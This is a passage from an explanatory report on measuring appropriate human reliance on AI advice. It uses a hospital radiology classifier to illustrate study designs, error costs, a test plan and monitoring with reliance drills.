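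Varying the system's trustworthiness shows whether a response informs users or merely persuades them. Suppose the hospital tests a response with versions 2 and 3 of the classifier, and radiologists working alone are right on 80% of portable images.

| Effect of the response on portable images | Version 2, right on 70% | Version 3, right on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| It informs radiologists | They follow the classifier less often | They follow the classifier more often |
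| It only persuades them | They follow the classifier more often | They follow the classifier more often |

A test of version 3 alone could not tell the two effects apart.

Miller describes several ways to run such a study. Participants can get to know two systems of different quality and then choose which one should do each new task, or they can get to know one system and choose between it and their own judgment. In both designs they choose before seeing the system's answer, so they must judge the system rather than the answer. Researchers can easily produce the worse system by adding random errors to the better one.

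Another design, by Schmidt and Biessmann, varies the quality of individual answers. It divides the information a person's answers share with the machine's by the information they share with the truth, and treats a ratio above 1 as too much trust. Suppose two findings are equally common, and someone copies a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each. Her answers share 1 bit of information with the classifier's and 0.28 bits with the truth, so the ratio is 3.6. But someone who always gave the opposite of the classifier's answer would get the same ratio, because her answers would be just as predictable from the classifier's. Miller objects instead that the ratio measures agreement, which is possible without reliance.

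### What recent studies measure

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) lists the usual measures of trust as agreement with the AI, the accuracy of final answers and people's own ratings. None of these separates over-reliance from under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) looked for experiments that went beyond these measures and found 22 published between 2018 and 2025. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance as such. Twenty of the 22 used participants without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

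Studies also use different kinds of questionnaires. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on people and robots, found that 26.5% of the articles used questions written for the particular study, while 20.6% used validated tools.

Some recent experiments do vary the system. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) compares calibrated and uncalibrated versions of a model. Jones and colleagues gave some groups a chatbot that was always right and others one that was always wrong. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each person got one of five introductions and then saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the AI performed. One introduction warned that small changes to an image, such as blurring,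 could greatly alter the AI's output.

Ventura and colleagues measured the gap between each person's trust and the AI's performance on the cases that person saw. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in this gap, and the introduction for about 3%. They infer that people noticed how good the predictions were. But the gap would have differed between sets even if everyone had given the same trust rating, because the AI's performance differed. The ratings themselves are better evidence, and the set of cases accounted for only about 6% of their variation.

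The experiment found no sign that calibration improved with experience. This is weak evidence that people cannot learn, since the participants did not see the correct diagnoses and the researchers could not get reliable results from their models of calibration over time. Participants also never had to decide whether to act on an assessment, which Miller requires for measuring reliance.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports both kinds of error for teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. On average, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the share of missed opportunities rose to 64.5%.

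### Weighing errors by their cost

Even a study that counts both kinds of error can reach the wrong conclusion if it only adds them up. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the developer changes how the system responds to users' doubts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that users reject | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs that users accept | 10 | 18 |
| Errors of reliance | 30 | 22 |
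| Total cost, if rejecting a right output costs 1 and accepting a wrong one costs 5 | 70 | 94 |

Users make fewer errors after the change, but the errors are more harmful. The change prevents 16 rejections of correct outputs but causes 8 acceptances of wrong ones, so it reduces total harm only if accepting a wrong output does less than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

Users have also become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Before the change, they accepted 75% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. Afterwards they accepted nearly all of both, 95% and 90%. If only half the outputs were right, errors would rise from about 38 to 48 per 100 outputs at the same acceptance rates. A study should therefore report the two rates separately, so a hospital can apply them to its own accuracy and costs.

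*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures errors by how much they reduce the payoff. Part of this loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the rest comes from following it in the wrong cases.

The scanner case shows the difference. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example of misplaced distrust, two radiologists are each right on 80% of images alone. Each would disagree with version 2 on 26 of 100 fixed images, where the classifier is right 18 times, and on 38 of 100 portable ones, where the classifier is right 14 times and the radiologist 24. If they know only the scanner type, their best rule is to follow the classifier on fixed images and their own judgment on portable ones. Each would then be right in 18 + 24 = 42 of the 64 disagreements.

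| Rule | Disagreements where the radiologist follows the classifier | Right decisions, on average | Lost by following it too often or too rarely | Lost by following it in the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 26 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| First radiologist follows it in 26 cases chosen at random | 26 | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| Second radiologist always follows it | 64 | 32 | 10 | 0 |

The two radiologists do equally badly for different reasons. The first relies on the classifier as often as she should, so measuring how often she follows it would not reveal her problem. She needs help telling which cases to trust it on. The second may overestimate the classifier and needs to know how its accuracy compares with his own.

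### A test plan

The hospital could test the accuracy figures as follows:

1. **Set the costs first.** Senior radiologists decide how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to raise a false alarm. If they wait until they have the results, they may choose costs that favor the response.
2. **Collect right and wrong findings in known proportions.** Use old images with confirmed diagnoses, so that no patient depends on the answers, and take findings from versions 2 and 3. The set can contain more errors than normal work does, provided the analysis adjusts for this.
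3. **Form a comparison group.** Assign radiologists at random to see the classifier's findings with or without the figures. The same person should not do both in random order, because she would remember the figures. If the response makes people wait, the comparison group should wait as long.
4. **Record each radiologist's own reading first.** As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice. If radiologists accept 18 wrong findings but had reached the same answer alone on 6, the classifier misled them at most 12 times.
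5. **Include genuine and baseless challenges.** If the response can change a finding, challenge both wrong and right findings, and report beneficial and harmful revisions separately. The baseless challenges should be as long and specific as the genuine ones, which they usually were not in Bui's experiments.
6. **Separate the results by object of distrust.** Accuracy figures might help 40 users who doubt the findings and do nothing for 10 who distrust the supplier. The average would look good, and the hospital would overlook the second group.
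7. **Test again later.** After two or three months, give the same people new images. Miller calls for more studies over long periods because trust changes with experience, and Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments still measure one-off interactions.

One department may not have enough data for this test. Each group must make about 390 independent decisions about wrong findings for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance rate from 50% to 40%. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so ten radiologists making 39 decisions each would provide less evidence than 390 people making one each. Several hospitals could pool their results, or a single hospital could test only for large effects.

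### When the system generates its answers

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so two participants may not be judging the same thing. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of containing an error, and each of the 20 people in a group sees one answer. The chance that nobody in the group sees an error is 12%, and the chance that four or more people do is 13%. Two groups could then differ in trust just because one happened to see more errors.

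*Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (Park, Dillmann and colleagues, 2026) describes related problems from the team's own four studies of in-car assistants and image-generation tools. In one of the in-car studies, delays and invented answers affected ratings meant to measure the interface. In a study of image generation, some participants blamed their own "bad writing" for unexpected pictures. A low rating could therefore reflect the model, the interface or the user's opinion of their own request.

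They recommend several remedies based on experience rather than tests of those remedies. Researchers can instruct the model to stay close to the task, prepare backup outputs in case it fails, and log every prompt, output and delay. Researchers should also label failures in the log, for example as "hallucination detected", and ask participants after each task what they expected the system to do and what they think it understood.

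Prepared outputs show everyone the same errors, but they can't respond to a user's objections. A test could combine them with live answers by giving all participants the same first answer and then letting the model reply to their objections. Afterwards, researchers could rerun the model on each objection many times to find out how often it changes its answer.

Analysts also have to match each rating to the right event. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that logs a chatbot's actions alongside users' trust ratings. Each entry pairs an action with the rating from the previous step, so the user's reaction to that action appears in the next entry. An analyst who overlooked this could conclude that an error had no effect and that the harmless answer after it had reduced trust.

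Acceptance and rejection are also poor measures when an answer is partly right. For numerical estimates, researchers can use weight of advice, which measures how far a user moves from their first estimate toward the AI's suggestion. If someone first estimates 40, the AI suggests 60 and she settles on 55, she has moved 15 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.75. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compares common measures and identifies this as the only one that works without a fixed set of choices. For a long text, researchers could list its false claims in advance and count how many the user keeps.

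Some questions have no answer that researchers can confirm is right. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) gives the example of a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Even if she trusted the AI appropriately, she may have decided badly, because she might have done better to wait or turn back. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration tests need known answers and stable goals, and that a conversation with an AI can change the user's goals. They suggest judging whether the user considered suitable goals, options and ways of deciding, but concede that this is hard to evaluate. Their objection does not rule out the test plan for collapsed lungs, because doctors can confirm whether a lung has collapsed. It matters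 more for a chatbot that advises people on changing careers.

### Signs of failure in use

A response that passed the test can still fail in daily work, and the hospital can watch for four signs:

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Trust ratings rise but accuracy does not | The response persuades users without informing them | How often users accept right and wrong findings |
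| Users stop objecting | They have given up, or they no longer look for errors | A random sample of accepted findings, reread by someone who has not seen them |
| Overrides move elsewhere | Users accept a finding on the screen, then correct it in the written report or ask a colleague | The final report, compared with the classifier's finding |
| Nobody updates the records | Staff file complaints but do not act on them | Complaints without an outcome, and records about old versions |

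Objections may fall because the classifier has improved, so the hospital should calculate how large a fall to expect from the improvement alone. At the challenge rates used earlier, the radiologist would challenge 320 of every 1,000 portable findings from version 2. If version 3 is right on 90% of portable findings and those rates stay the same, she would challenge 240. A fall to 100 would mean her behavior had changed as well, and she might be missing errors she used to catch.

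*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a direct check for this. An organisation deliberately adds mistakes to an AI's advice and sees whether users catch them, much as companies test staff with fake scam emails. The hospital could run these drills on old images in a practice session, which would be less realistic than daily work but would not endanger patients. The drills should also include correct findings, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would pass.

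Drills can also cause some of the failures they are meant to detect. Hunter and colleagues warn that users may become too suspicious of good advice, or switch to AI systems that their employer does not monitor. They recommend explaining a drill's purpose to users afterwards. A hospital that saw fewer overrides after a drill would need to check whether radiologists were still using the classifier.

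Out-of-date records are easier to find. Six months after version 3 arrives, a program can search for users whose only trust record is about version 2, and for remedies still marked "collecting".
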